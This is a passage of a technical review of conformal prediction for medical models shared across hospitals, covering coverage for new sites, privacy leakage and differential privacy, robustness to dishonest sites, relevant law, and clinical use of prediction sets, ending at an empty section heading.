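A hospital about to install the model cares about all its future patients, so it needs the high-probability guarantee that Duchi and colleagues define for an unseen site. Under this guarantee, the prediction sets cover at least 1 − α of the new site's patients with probability at least 1 − δ.

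Their split method has three steps:

1. Some sites train the model. The other K are for calibration.
2. Each calibration site computes its own split conformal threshold for a target of 1 − α.
3. The server sorts the K thresholds and takes the one at rank ⌈(1 − δ)(K + 1)⌉.

The proof repeats the rank argument with sites in place of patients. If the new site had labelled all its patients, it could compute its own threshold. That threshold is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 thresholds, so with probability at least 1 − δ it is no higher than the server's. The server's threshold then covers at least as many of the new site's patients as the site's own would. Patients within a site need not be exchangeable, so the argument holds despite outbreaks or gradual changes within a hospital, provided that whole hospitals remain exchangeable.

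With 20 calibration hospitals, the server uses the second-largest threshold for δ = 0.1 and the largest for δ = 0.05. It needs at least 1/δ − 1 hospitals to reach confidence 1 − δ. The calculation resembles the quantile of quantiles for sites whose patients are alike, but the rank is much higher. In the earlier example of five hospitals whose patients were alike, the server could use the median threshold. If the hospitals may differ and the guarantee must cover a new one, even the largest of the five thresholds gives only 5/6, or 83%, confidence.

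This also extends the largest-threshold rule from member hospitals to new ones. If K hospitals took no part in training, the largest of their thresholds achieves the target coverage at the next hospital with probability at least K/(K + 1).

#### Electrodes and camera traps

Duchi and colleagues tested the method on 15 electrodes that measure dopamine, each with about 20,000 observations, and on 219 wildlife cameras with an average of 874 images each, treating each electrode or camera as a site. They also tested a jackknife version, which trains one model per site, each with a different site left out. This version uses every site for both training and calibration, but its prediction sets must allow for disagreement between the models.

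In the dopamine experiment, only five electrodes were available for training and calibration together. For δ below 0.33, the split method always returned the whole possible range, from 0 to 2,000 nanomolar, however low the coverage target within each site. Having 20,000 observations per electrode did not compensate for having so few electrodes. The jackknife gave shorter intervals here, but the split method gave smaller sets in the wildlife experiment, which had 50 cameras for training and calibration and 169 for testing. Both methods reached the required coverage. When Duchi and colleagues matched the overall coverage of their split method to that of HCP, the HCP sets were slightly smaller.

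### Using a few labelled cases from the new hospital

Duchi and colleagues rescale the thresholds using a handful of local cases, which can show whether the new hospital is an easy or a difficult one. Every site, including the new one, draws the same small number of labelled cases and computes a high quantile of their scores. With 20 or 30 cases, as in the experiments, this quantile is the largest score. Each calibration site divides its threshold by its quantile, the server picks a high-ranking ratio as before, and the new site multiplies that ratio by its own quantile. A difficult site then no longer widens the sets at an easy one. Coverage stayed valid in both experiments and the sets became smaller on average, though for the dopamine data the benefit almost vanished at targets close to 100%.

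Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, instead bring the new site's cases into the calibration itself. HCP cannot do this directly. Suppose that the new hospital has labelled o cases so far because it opened its service last month, while the other hospitals have collected cases for years. The groups then differ in a way that identifies the newcomer, and hierarchical exchangeability fails. The generalised method, GHCP, repairs this by giving the new hospital a borrowed size:

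1. The network selects hospitals with more than o labelled cases. In the version that the paper tests, it keeps at most half the network's hospitals, those with sizes closest to o.
2. It picks one of the selected hospitals at random as a donor. The new hospital takes over the donor's number of cases, N, and the donor's own cases drop out of the calibration.
3. The hospitals not selected train a common model. Every remaining hospital then adapts this model with its first ⌊o/2⌋ cases, in the simplest version by moving each prediction towards the average outcome of those cases.
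4. The remaining hospitals and the new one get equal weights, which each shares among its N (or its own number) minus ⌊o/2⌋ calibration cases. The new hospital's observed scores enter the list, and only its N − o missing cases sit at infinity.

Coverage for the new hospital's next patient is then at least 1 − α. The theorem assumes that the hospitals are exchangeable, that patients within a hospital are independent draws, and that a hospital's number of cases carries no information about its patients. The last assumption is doubtful because the biggest hospitals often take the difficult referrals, and HCP does not need it. Mallick and colleagues report that moderate violations can have little effect in simulations, but the guarantee no longer applies.

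The assumption is unnecessary if every calibration hospital has more than o labelled cases. Each one draws o + 1 cases at random and sets the rest aside. The new hospital's o labelled cases and its next patient form a group of the same size, so no donor is needed and only one score is missing. With ten calibration hospitals and five labelled cases at the new one, the share at infinity is 1/66, or 1.5%, instead of the 9.1% under HCP. However, the threshold varies more because it depends on fewer cases.

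#### Simulation and census results

Mallick and colleagues simulated 20 sites with 21 cases each, plus a new site. With ten calibration sites and a 95% coverage target, HCP could only return infinite intervals. GHCP returned finite intervals once the new site had at least 14 labelled cases.

They also predicted the incomes of recent immigrants in California from census survey data, with 212 local areas as the sites. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 20 areas and one new area at random. The table shows coverage and mean interval width for a 90% target.

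| Labelled cases from the new site | Simulation | Census incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (HCP) | 92.6%, 33.5 | 98.3%, $531,000 |
| 5 | 92.5%, 27.5 | 97.0%, $316,000 |
| 10 | 91.8%, 21.2 | 96.3%, $248,000 |
| 15 | 91.0%, 17.5 | 95.0%, $201,000 |
| 20 | 89.3%, 13.6 | 93.8%, $175,000 |

Twenty local cases cut the interval width by 60% in the simulation and 67% in the census data. The 89.3% coverage is within sampling error of the target. Most of the gain in the simulation came from adapting the model. Without that step, 20 cases reduced the width only to 26.7. The simulation favoured adaptation, because average outcomes differed much more between sites than the outcomes of similar cases did within a site.

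A hospital with 20 labelled cases can instead calibrate the finished model on its own data. This needs only nine cases for a 90% target, and the average guarantee then applies to that hospital, whereas GHCP's is an average over all the hospitals that might have been the new one. In the census test, local calibration with 20 cases gave a mean width of $211,000, compared with $175,000 for GHCP. But this baseline also trained its own model on ten of the 20 cases, which a hospital with access to the network's model would not need to do. The case for GHCP is strongest when a hospital has fewer than nine labelled cases.

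### Moving a model without new labels

A new hospital with many unlabelled records but no labels can instead assume covariate shift and reweight another hospital's cases by density ratios. This approach does not require the hospitals to be draws from a common pool, and one source hospital is enough.

In *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, Tuwani and Beam (2023) tested this on intensive-care records from the eICU database, which covers 208 US hospitals. They used 16 hospitals for predicting death, seven for identifying which of eight conditions a patient had, and 15 for predicting the remaining days in intensive care. For each pair of hospitals, they trained and calibrated a model at one and applied it at the other. They calculated the weights using a classifier trained on unlabelled records from both hospitals. The table compares ordinary and weighted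 calibration at a 90% target, averaged over 100 random splits of the source hospital's data.

| Task | Evaluations below 90% coverage: ordinary | Weighted | Mean set size: ordinary | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 63% | 5% | 1.31 labels | 1.64 labels |
| Conditions | 78% | 27% | 4.85 | 6.81 |
| Remaining stay | 60% | 10% | 7.9 days | 34.0 days |

A method with exactly 90% coverage would fall slightly below the target in about half of all evaluations, so the failure rates for ordinary calibration overstate the problem. Some of the shortfalls were still large, up to about 30 percentage points for death and remaining stay, and weighting corrected most of them. Weighting also helped within ethnic groups. For predicted deaths, weighted calibration reached 90% coverage in five of six groups, compared with one for ordinary calibration.

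The larger sets limit how useful this is. Death has only two possible labels, so an average set size of 1.64 means that at least 64% of patients got both. For the conditions, the set was often as large as it could be. An interval 34 days wide doesn't help plan beds on a unit where patients typically stay two or three days. The sets and intervals were probably this large because the hospitals were very easy to tell apart. Given one patient from each of two hospitals, the classifier ranked them correctly 94% of the time on average, so a few source patients must have received most of the weight.

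Tuwani and Beam take the low failure rates as evidence that covariate shift accounts for most of the difference between hospitals. The set sizes weaken this inference, because very large sets reach 90% coverage even when the covariate shift assumption is wrong. Patients with the same recorded features could easily have different risks at the two hospitals because of differences in treatment policies or in what doctors leave unrecorded, and unlabelled records would not reveal this.

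Errors in the estimated weights weaken the guarantee, as they do under label shift. According to *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026), the loss is bounded by the distance between the new hospital's population and the population the weights describe.

### Running these methods on summaries

None of the methods for new sites was designed for data kept at separate hospitals, but most of the calibration could run without moving records. The method of Duchi and colleagues is the easiest to adapt because each hospital sends one threshold, as it would for the largest-threshold rule. For rescaling, each hospital sends one ratio instead.

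HCP needs only the share of each hospital's scores that lies below a given value. The hospitals could send compressed summaries like those of Wen and colleagues, and the server would give each summary the same total weight before combining them. *FedCF* names DDSketch as an alternative to T-Digest. An error in a summary lowers the guarantee, as it does for a network mixture. Each hospital could instead draw one patient and send only that patient's score, but the server would then receive a real patient's score rather than a summary.

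Under GHCP, the hospitals would first disclose how many labelled cases they have, so that the server could choose a donor. Each hospital could adapt the model and compute its scores locally, then send a summary. The new hospital could combine the others' summaries with its own scores without disclosing those scores.

The hospitals reserved for calibration must stay out of the federated training, so the model cannot learn from their patients. The jackknife avoids this loss, but a network of 20 hospitals would have to run federated training 20 times. Reweighting without labels requires a classifier trained on patients from both hospitals. Tuwani and Beam pooled the two hospitals' records to train theirs, but federated learning could train the classifier without pooling, as it does in PFWCP.

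## Deciding what leaves each site

Keeping records at each hospital is not in itself a privacy guarantee. Humbert and colleagues note that people often credit federated methods with protecting privacy, although these still leak information about the local data. How much they can leak depends on what the hospitals send:

| Method | What leaves a site | When |
|---|---|---|
| Own threshold | Nothing | – |
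| Pooled scores | Every calibration score | Once per calibration |
| Search for the pooled threshold | Counts of scores below proposed values | About ten rounds per calibration |
| T-Digest or histogram | A summary of the scores, sometimes one per patient group | Once per calibration |
| Quantile of quantiles, averaged or largest threshold | One score | Once per calibration |
| Density-ratio weighting | Updates to a classifier, or averages and covariances of patient features | Before calibration; for PFWCP also with each new patient |
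| MS-RLCP | A new patient's features with noise added, and the share of cases nearby | With each new patient |
| TrustFed | A threshold, a new patient's features and a distance | Threshold once, the rest with each new patient |

TrustFed sends a new patient's features to every hospital in the network, including those that have never treated the patient. Kumar and colleagues write that no images, labels or features leave a site, which is true of the calibration cases but not of the new patient.

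The distances that sites return also reveal information about the calibration cases. If someone submits a scan and a site returns a distance of zero, the site almost certainly holds that scan. A dishonest server could also submit made-up features. With d features per scan, the distances from d + 1 well-chosen points to the same case determine all of that case's features. If each scan has 500 features, about 500 queries could therefore recover all of them for one patient's scan.

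### What a score or threshold can reveal

A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a dataset contains a particular person's record. If the calibration cases all come from an HIV clinic, membership alone reveals a diagnosis.

A threshold is normally one patient's score, with many decimal places. Suppose a hospital sends the threshold 0.8213746, and an attacker has the model and a patient's scan. The attacker computes the scan's score for each possible diagnosis. If the score for embolism is exactly 0.8213746, the patient was almost certainly a calibration case with a confirmed embolism. If the hospital sends its full list of scores, the same test works for every calibration patient. Rounding the threshold up to 0.83 prevents the exact match without lowering coverage, but gives no guarantee against other attacks.

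Keeping the threshold secret helps little if outsiders can see the prediction sets and the model's probabilities. The threshold must lie between the highest score of any diagnosis included in a set and the lowest score of any diagnosis left out, and each new patient can narrow this range. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites experiments in which membership attacks succeeded more often when the attacker had prediction sets.

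Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) point out in *Private Prediction Sets* that training the model privately does not protect the calibration cases, which the hospital uses only after training.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a released result can depend on any one person. It requires some randomness in the result. A procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set O of possible results,

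P(A(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ O).

A smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient is in the data. The result can raise this to at most 52.5% if ε = 0.1, 73% if ε = 1, and 99.995% if ε = 10, which is hardly any protection. A weaker version of the guarantee adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side.

Privacy losses from the same data add up. A hospital that recalibrates every month on the same cases, with ε = 1 each time, can guarantee only ε = 12 for the year. TrustFed's distances are hard to protect because each site returns one for every new patient, so the losses add up quickly, and because removing a single case can change a distance a lot.

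#### Offsetting the noise with a higher threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues divide the range of scores into m bins and choose a bin edge at random as the private threshold, favouring edges close to the desired rank. In Humbert and colleagues' version, at the 90% level, an edge's probability falls by a factor of e^(ε/2) for each rank it is too low, but only by e^(ε/18) for each rank it is too high. The noise therefore tends to make the prediction sets too large. The formula printed in Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues' 2021 paper lacks a scaling factor that Humbert and colleagues include, and without it the privacy loss at this level can be five times the stated ε.

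The threshold can still come out too low by chance, so the hospital aims for a level above 90%:

q = (n + 1)(1 − α) / (n(1 − γα)) + (2/(εn)) ln(m/(γα)).

The second term is a safety margin for the noise, which exceeds this margin with a probability of at most γα. Dividing by 1 − γα in the first term makes up for those cases. The hospital can choose any γ between 0 and 1, and the best choice is the one that makes q smallest. With 100 bins and a 90% target, the formula gives these levels:

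| Calibration cases | ε = 10 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.2% | above 100% | above 100% |
| 1,000 | 90.4% | 92.4% | above 100% |
| 5,000 | 90.1% | 90.6% | 94.4% |

If the level is above 100%, there is no useful threshold. To avoid this, a hospital needs nine cases if it adds no noise for privacy, a little over 210 for ε = 1, and about 2,000 for ε = 0.1. A teaching hospital can therefore add the noise and still get a useful threshold, but a clinic with 20 cases cannot.

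#### A private quantile of quantiles

Humbert and colleagues also give a version of the quantile of quantiles in which each site adds the noise itself, so that it need not trust the server. To offset the noise, the server asks each of the m sites for a score that is higher by

(2/ε) ln(B / (1 − (1 − γα)^(1/m)))

ranks, rounded up, where B is now the number of bins. The average guarantee of 90% still holds. With five sites, 100 bins and γ = 0.1, the correction is 3 ranks for ε = 10, 5 for ε = 5 and 22 for ε = 1. The five hospitals with 20 cases each from the earlier example could not use ε = 1, because they do not have 22 ranks to go up.

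The paper tested this on protein and bicycle-rental data, with five sites of 200 cases each. Average coverage was at least 90% at all three privacy levels, but it rose well above that target as ε fell. Humbert and colleagues suspect that the correction is stronger than necessary.

If model training is ε₁-private, calibration is ε₂-private, and they use different patients, the whole procedure has a privacy level of max(ε₁, ε₂) rather than ε₁ + ε₂. Private training tends to make the prediction sets larger, because limiting each training case's influence makes the model's probabilities less accurate.

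### More recent private methods

*Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search* (Romanus and Molinari, 2025) introduces P-COQS, which searches for the threshold by repeated counts, as in the multi-round search described earlier, but adds random noise to each count. P-COQS does not raise the target to offset the noise, so coverage may fall slightly short.

They compared it with the method of Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues on simulated data with two labels, 2,400 calibration cases and a 90% target. The table shows coverage and mean set size.

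| Stated privacy level | Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues | P-COQS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0%, 2.00 | 90.0%, 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 94.0%, 1.57 | 90.0%, 1.40 |
| 1 | 92.2%, 1.48 | 90.0%, 1.40 |
| 10 | 90.2%, 1.41 | 90.0%, 1.40 |

This comparison overstates P-COQS's advantage. P-COQS measures privacy with ρ, the parameter of a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, and the paper treats ρ as equal to ε. By the paper's conversion formula, ρ = 0.1 corresponds to ε = 2.2 with δ = 0.00001. At roughly that ε, the older method's sets had about 1.44 labels, which removes most of P-COQS's advantage.

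The paper also bounds the loss of coverage. For 3,000 cases and ρ = 0.1, it reports a loss of at most 1.5 percentage points with 99% confidence, but its formula gives 1.8. The paper seems to have used a natural logarithm where the formula has base 2. The loss is larger for small samples. With 24 calibration cases, coverage averaged 85%.

On chest X-rays with three possible labels and 1,000 calibration cases, P-COQS came close to 90% coverage. Its prediction sets were about as large as those produced without privacy and smaller than the older method's. Private training lowered the model's accuracy from 70% to 64%, and all methods then produced larger sets.

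DPCP, the method in *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trains and calibrates on the same cases instead of splitting the data. This would normally make the scores too low, but differential privacy limits the problem because a privately trained model can depend only slightly on any one case. DPCP lowers the permitted miss rate from α to e^(−ε₁)(α − δ) to allow for the remaining dependence, and then by a further 2/(nε₂) for the noise in the threshold. Since training and calibration use the same patients, the total privacy loss is ε₁ + ε₂.

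For 2,000 cases and a total ε of 0.1, split evenly, DPCP uses a level of about 92.5%. A private split method would have only 1,000 calibration cases and could not produce a useful threshold. Tests on nine standard datasets with this ε and a 90% target support this. On the smaller datasets, the split method almost always chose the largest score, whereas DPCP usually gave shorter intervals with coverage closer to 90%.

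However, the proof of DPCP's coverage assumes that every threshold it might choose already has close to the right miss rate for the trained model, which is much of what calibration is supposed to establish. Wu and colleagues also estimate that the noise shifts the threshold's level by something on the order of log(n)/(nε), which is more than the 2/(nε) correction for large n. DPCP has good experimental results, but a hospital that needs a guarantee without such assumptions should use the larger correction.

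*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes two methods that add noise before the data reach a server. The first randomly changes some diagnoses and then corrects the threshold for the false labels, which reduces the guaranteed coverage by a small amount Δ. It hides the diagnosis but not the patient's other data. The second computes scores locally and uses a noisy search, as P-COQS does. It fits a hospital network better because only answers about scores leave the site.

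### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation gives a server the sum of the sites' messages without showing it any single message. In a simple version, each pair of sites agrees on a random number, which one site adds to its message and the other subtracts from its own. Each message then looks random, but the random numbers cancel out in the sum.

For the quantile of quantiles, each site can send a list with a one for the bin that contains its threshold and zeros for the other bins. The server can use the sum of these lists to count the thresholds in each bin and find the bin that contains the kth smallest. If the sites instead send the number of scores in each bin, the server can find the pooled threshold to within one bin.

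The server can then no longer link each message to its site, so the sites can add less noise for the same privacy. Humbert and colleagues estimate that the noise falls by a factor of about √m for m sites, which would make the rank correction roughly five times smaller for 25 sites. Secure shuffling, which delivers the messages in random order, has the same effect.

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's message but reveals the sum. With only two hospitals, each can subtract its own message from the sum to get the other's. If a third hospital joins and the others' data stay the same, the change in the sum is the new hospital's message. The final threshold can also reveal a patient's score unless the sites add noise or use coarse bins. The server cannot check whether a hidden message is true.

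### False scores

A site may send false scores through dishonesty or a software error. Suppose ten similar hospitals with 100 cases each use the 901st smallest of their 1,000 scores as the threshold. If one hospital sends only zeros, the threshold drops to the 801st of the 900 true scores, and coverage falls to 88.9%. If it sends only ones, the threshold rises to 1, and every patient in the network gets a list of all possible diagnoses.

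With a share p of false 0s, coverage falls to about (0.9 − p)/(1 − p), or 83% for p = 40%. False 0s are more dangerous than false 1s because the lists look normal, while the damage from false 1s is easier to see.

A median of the sites' thresholds barely changes if one site reports a false one. Under the largest-threshold rule, one site can fill everyone's lists but cannot lower the threshold below what the other sites need. In TrustFed, a site that always returns a distance of zero is among the nearest for every patient. With N = 1, its threshold would apply to the whole network, and if that threshold were zero, almost every list would be empty.

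#### Rob-FCP

Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, developed the first defence with a proven coverage bound. "Byzantine" is the usual term for sites that may send anything at all. Their method, Rob-FCP, assumes that most sites are honest and that the server knows how many cases each one has:

1. Each site divides the range of scores into H bins and sends the share of its scores in each.
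2. The server measures the distance between every two sites' histograms.
3. It gives each site a suspicion score, the average distance to its K_b − 1 nearest neighbours, where K_b is the number of honest sites.
4. It keeps the K_b sites with the lowest suspicion scores and computes the threshold from their histograms.

If K_b is unknown, the server tries every possible value. For each value, it fits a bell-shaped distribution to the least suspicious sites. It then picks the value for which the distribution fits those sites best and the remaining sites worst.

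The theorem limits the loss of coverage to three terms. One comes from the approximation of the scores by histograms, and another from differences between the honest sites. The third, for sampling error and false reports, is

H z/(2√n) × (1 + 2N_m/(n(1 − τ))),

where n is the number of cases at the smallest honest site, N_m the total number at dishonest sites, τ the ratio of dishonest to honest sites and z a normal quantile that depends on the confidence level. For ten hospitals with 1,000 cases each, one of them dishonest, and ten bins, this term alone is about 177 percentage points at 95% confidence. To bring it down to 5 points, each hospital would need more than a million cases. The theorem shows that coverage approaches the target as the sites grow, but it guarantees nothing for a network of ordinary size.

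The experiments are much more encouraging. Kang and colleagues made 40% of the simulated sites dishonest. The table shows coverage, against a 90% target, and mean set size on the two medical datasets.

| Data | What dishonest sites report | No defence | Rob-FCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages (6 labels) | All cases fit perfectly | 83.5%, 1.10 | 90.1%, 1.37 |
| | All cases fit as badly as possible | 100%, 6.00 | 90.1%, 1.37 |
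| | Scores with random noise | 93.7%, 1.61 | 90.0%, 1.36 |
| Colon tissue (9 labels) | All cases fit perfectly | 83.7%, 1.06 | 90.0%, 1.36 |
| | All cases fit as badly as possible | 100%, 9.00 | 90.0%, 1.34 |
| | Scores with random noise | 100%, 6.94 | 92.6%, 1.59 |

Without a defence, the perfect-fit reports lowered coverage almost exactly to the 83% that the simple formula predicts.

#### Partial sharing

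Rob-FCP protects only the calibration. A dishonest site can also corrupt the model during training, which makes honest sites' scores higher and more varied, so false scores are harder to spot. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) addresses both stages with a method called PRISM-FCP. In each training round, a site sends only a random selection of M of the model's D parameters. If a dishonest site adds random noise to its update, the expected squared size of the noise that gets through is multiplied by M/D. Learning also slows down, so the final model is better only if the reduction in noise outweighs the slower learning. During calibration, the server filters the sites by their histograms, much as in Rob-FCP.

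In a simulation with 100 sites, 20 of them dishonest, PRISM-FCP and the method it was compared with both had about 90% coverage, but PRISM-FCP's intervals were 14% narrower, and it sent only 30% of the parameters in each round. On data about superconducting materials, sending a quarter of the parameters reduced the mean interval width from 74 to 64 kelvin. The theory covers only linear models and noise that does not depend on which parameters a site sends, so a cleverer attacker might do more damage. Lari and colleagues also found that false scores were harder to detect when the added noise was small.

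Finer histograms help the server find dishonest sites but reveal more about patients. In the superconductor experiment, the server caught 72% to 74% of dishonest sites with 25 bins and over 99% with 200. For a hospital with 100 cases, though, a histogram with 200 bins is practically a list of rounded scores. Filtering also requires the server to see each site's histogram, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

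### When an honest hospital looks dishonest

These filters measure how unusual a site is, and an honest hospital can be unusual. Suppose 10% of scores are above 0.5 at each of four general hospitals, 40% are above 0.5 at a referral hospital, and a sixth, dishonest hospital reports no scores above 0.5. Because one site is known to be dishonest, the server removes the site furthest from the others, which is the referral hospital. The false scores stay in and the scores of the most difficult patients are removed, and both errors lower the threshold. A server set to remove one site would remove the referral hospital even if every site were honest.

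The theory does not rule this out. The coverage that Rob-FCP guarantees falls as honest sites differ more from one another. PRISM-FCP's filtering theorem assumes that all honest sites would have the same score distribution under an ideal model. When Kang and colleagues varied how much the sites' label mixes differed, Rob-FCP kept coverage between 88.7% and 91.3%, but these figures are averages over a common test set, so they do not show the coverage for patients at a site that the filter has removed.

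A network should therefore check the labels and software of a hospital with a high suspicion score before excluding it. In the meantime, the hospital can use a threshold calculated from its own cases, if it has enough of them.

### How the law treats shared summaries

In both the EU and the US, how the law treats a summary depends largely on whether someone could use it to identify a patient. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not cover anonymous information, and its recital 26 bases the test for anonymity on all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. In *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025, the EU Court of Justice added that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for every recipient. A rounded threshold computed from 5,000 patients would probably count as anonymous, but three scores from patients with a rare disease might not. TrustFed sends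 out a new patient's features, which are data about one individual and need more care.

The European Health Data Space Regulation, in force since 26 March 2025, requires users with a permit, for instance to test an algorithm, to work on health records inside a secure processing environment. They may download only non-personal data, such as anonymised statistics. Under the regulation as adopted, most of these rules apply from 26 March 2029.

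In the United States, the HIPAA Privacy Rule does not restrict the use of de-identified health information. Guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services, dated 26 November 2012, describes two ways to de-identify data. A hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, provided it does not know that the remaining information could identify someone, or it can have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. The rule also lets hospitals share identifiable information for treatment without the patient's authorization. This might cover TrustFed's queries about a new patient, but it would not cover research on them. None of these laws sets a value for ε, so differential privacy can support a claim that a summary is anonymous but is not enough to establish it.

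## Using prediction sets in clinical decisions

However hospitals calibrate the threshold, it only produces a prediction set, and a doctor still has to decide whether to treat, order a scan or send the patient home. Jessica Hullman writes in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* that prediction sets attract interest in medicine partly because they can help doctors rule a critical condition in or out.

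A doctor can act on a prediction set that contains a single diagnosis, and can stop looking for a dangerous condition that the set excludes. When several diagnoses remain, the doctor can order a test that distinguishes them, or refer the case to a specialist if the set is too large to be useful. Average coverage is not enough to guarantee that the first two actions are safe, because each depends on its own probability. Acting on a single diagnosis is safe only if single-diagnosis sets are usually correct, and ruling out an embolism is safe only if few patients whose sets exclude it have one.

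*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to act on a prediction set is not fully defined. Suppose a patient's prediction set contains pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. The doctor might treat the pneumonia first if the chance of an embolism is 2%, but the patient needs a scan at once if it is 40%. The set can be the same in both cases, so the doctor also needs some estimate of the probabilities.

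### Coverage among the patients a doctor acts on

Suppose that 1,000 patients arrive with a suspected embolism and 300 of them have one. The model has two possible answers, and its sets have exactly 90% coverage:

| Prediction set | Patients | Patients with an embolism | Sets without the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers | 400 | 130 | 0 |
| Embolism only | 150 | 110 | 40 |
| No embolism only | 450 | 60 | 60 |

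A set with both answers cannot be wrong, so all 100 errors are among the 600 patients with a single label. Only 500 of those labels (83%) are right. If doctors sent home everyone whose set contained only "no embolism", 13% of those patients would have an embolism, and the hospital would miss one embolism in five.

In general, if there are two possible answers and no set is empty,

accuracy of single labels = 1 − (share of all sets that miss) / (share of patients with a single label).

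With 90% coverage, if all the errors fall among patients who get a single label, those labels are right 80% of the time when half the patients get one, and only 50% of the time when a fifth do. As the model refers more cases to a doctor, 90% coverage becomes a weaker guarantee for the cases it decides.

Calibrating each diagnosis separately gives a better guarantee for ruling out a disease. With 90% coverage of embolisms, the hospital would miss on average at most 30 of the 300 patients who have one, and with 99% coverage at most three. The risk for a patient whose set excludes embolism still depends on how many other patients' sets exclude it. If the 30 missed patients are among 400 whose sets contain only "no embolism", the average risk for those 400 is 7.5%.

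In *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, Yaseen, Hippe and colleagues (2026) used scans and blood tests to predict whether patients with advanced lung cancer would respond to chemotherapy combined with immunotherapy, with an 80% coverage target. Of the 27 evaluable patients, 24 got a single label before treatment, and 18 of those labels were right (75%). The other three got both labels, which brought coverage to 21 of 27 (78%). The model's best guess was also right for 21 of the 27, including all three patients with both labels, so withholding a prediction for those three lowered accuracy from 78% to 75%.

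With new measurements taken after three weeks of treatment, prediction sets containing a single label were right for 18 of 23 patients (78%), while the best guess was right for 19 of all 27 (70%). This was the expected pattern, but with so few patients, one case changes either figure by about four percentage points. All the patients came from one centre, and Yaseen and colleagues tested each one with a model trained on the others, so the study had no separate test set.

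### Withholding uncertain predictions

Selective prediction means answering only the cases where a model seems reliable. Lu and colleagues tried this on the Fitzpatrick17k skin images, which cover 114 possible conditions. The model's top diagnosis was right for 53% of all images. When they withheld the half with the largest prediction sets, accuracy on the rest rose to 77%. Withholding 80% raised it to 95%.

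An overall accuracy of 53% implies that the top diagnosis was right for only about 29% of the images in the withheld half, all of which a dermatologist would have to examine. In a network with a common threshold, a referral hospital might get answers for very few of its patients.

Lu and colleagues call the approach a heuristic, without a coverage guarantee for the images it keeps. The 90% average guarantee still implies average coverage of at least 80% in the retained half, even if that half contains every miss. But coverage does not measure how often the top diagnosis is right. The test used random splits of one dataset and simulated sites, so the gain could be smaller at a new hospital.

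A hospital can get a guarantee for the answers it acts on by first fixing the rule for selecting them. For example, it might decide to act only when the model gives its top diagnosis a probability of at least 95%. It then uses the model's output to find new cases that meet this rule, labels only those, and counts the wrong answers. If there are none among 59 cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate for such cases is below about 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below about 1%, it needs 299 cases without an error.

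Hospitals can test a rule together by each sending two counts, the number of cases that passed and the number of wrong answers. If patients differ between hospitals, the result applies only to a mix of patients like the one they tested. If the hospitals try many rules on the same cases and keep the best, they need a stricter test, because that rule may have done well by luck.

### Limiting a harm instead of the miss rate

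Coverage gives a missed embolism the same weight as a missed asthma attack. *Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (2025), a study of checks on radiotherapy, argues that a bound on a chosen risk suits risk-sensitive settings better than coverage alone. Such methods are known as risk control. One version extends split conformal prediction:

1. The hospital assigns a loss between 0 and 1 to each possible mistake. It might choose 1 for leaving an embolism off the list and 0.1 for leaving off asthma.
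2. For each possible threshold, it adds up the losses of its n calibration patients.
3. It uses the lowest threshold for which (total loss + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α.

The average loss for a new patient is then at most α, provided that raising the threshold never increases anyone's loss. The "+ 1" stands for the new patient, whose loss is unknown but cannot exceed 1. If the hospital knew that loss, it could choose the lowest threshold at which the average over all n + 1 patients was at most α. Because the patients are exchangeable, the new patient's expected loss at that threshold would also be at most α. The hospital instead assumes that the new patient's loss is 1, which can only raise the threshold and so cannot increase the actual loss.

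If every miss has a loss of 1, this is the ordinary split conformal procedure. With the unequal losses, 99 calibration patients and a limit of 0.02, the hospital can accept a total loss of 1 across the calibration patients, which is one missed embolism or ten missed asthma attacks.

A limit on missed cases can be a share of all patients or a share of patients with the disease, and the difference is large when the disease is rare. Suppose that one patient in 100 has cancer. A limit of one missed cancer per 1,000 patients allows the hospital to miss 10% of cancers. To calibrate for this limit, the hospital needs at least 999 patients, most of whom can be healthy. A limit of 1% of cancers missed is ten times stricter, but the hospital must calibrate on cancer patients separately, so it needs at least 99 patients with confirmed cancer.

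The procedure cannot limit both missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies, because a higher threshold usually leads to more unnecessary biopsies. The hospital can set a limit on missed cancers, count the extra biopsies and decide whether fewer missed cancers justify them.

#### Across several sites

Each site in a network needs to share only its number of cases and its total loss at each candidate threshold. The server adds these up, and secure aggregation can hide the individual sites' figures. If all N calibration cases come from similar patients, the rule above applies with N in place of n.

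If the K sites differ, the argument with one future patient at every site gives a similar rule for the network mixture, with the same site weights as in Lu and colleagues' theorem:

(total loss + K)/(N + K) ≤ α.

Suppose ten hospitals have 100 cases each. With a harm limit of 2%, the total loss can be about 19 if the hospitals are alike and 10 if they may differ. With a limit of 1%, the allowed totals are 9 and 0.1, so allowing for differences leaves almost no room for error. To limit the harm at every hospital, each can compute its own threshold for the chosen limit, and the network can use the largest. A higher threshold never increases the loss, so this works for the same reason as the largest-threshold rule for coverage.

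### Prostate biopsies and cervical smears

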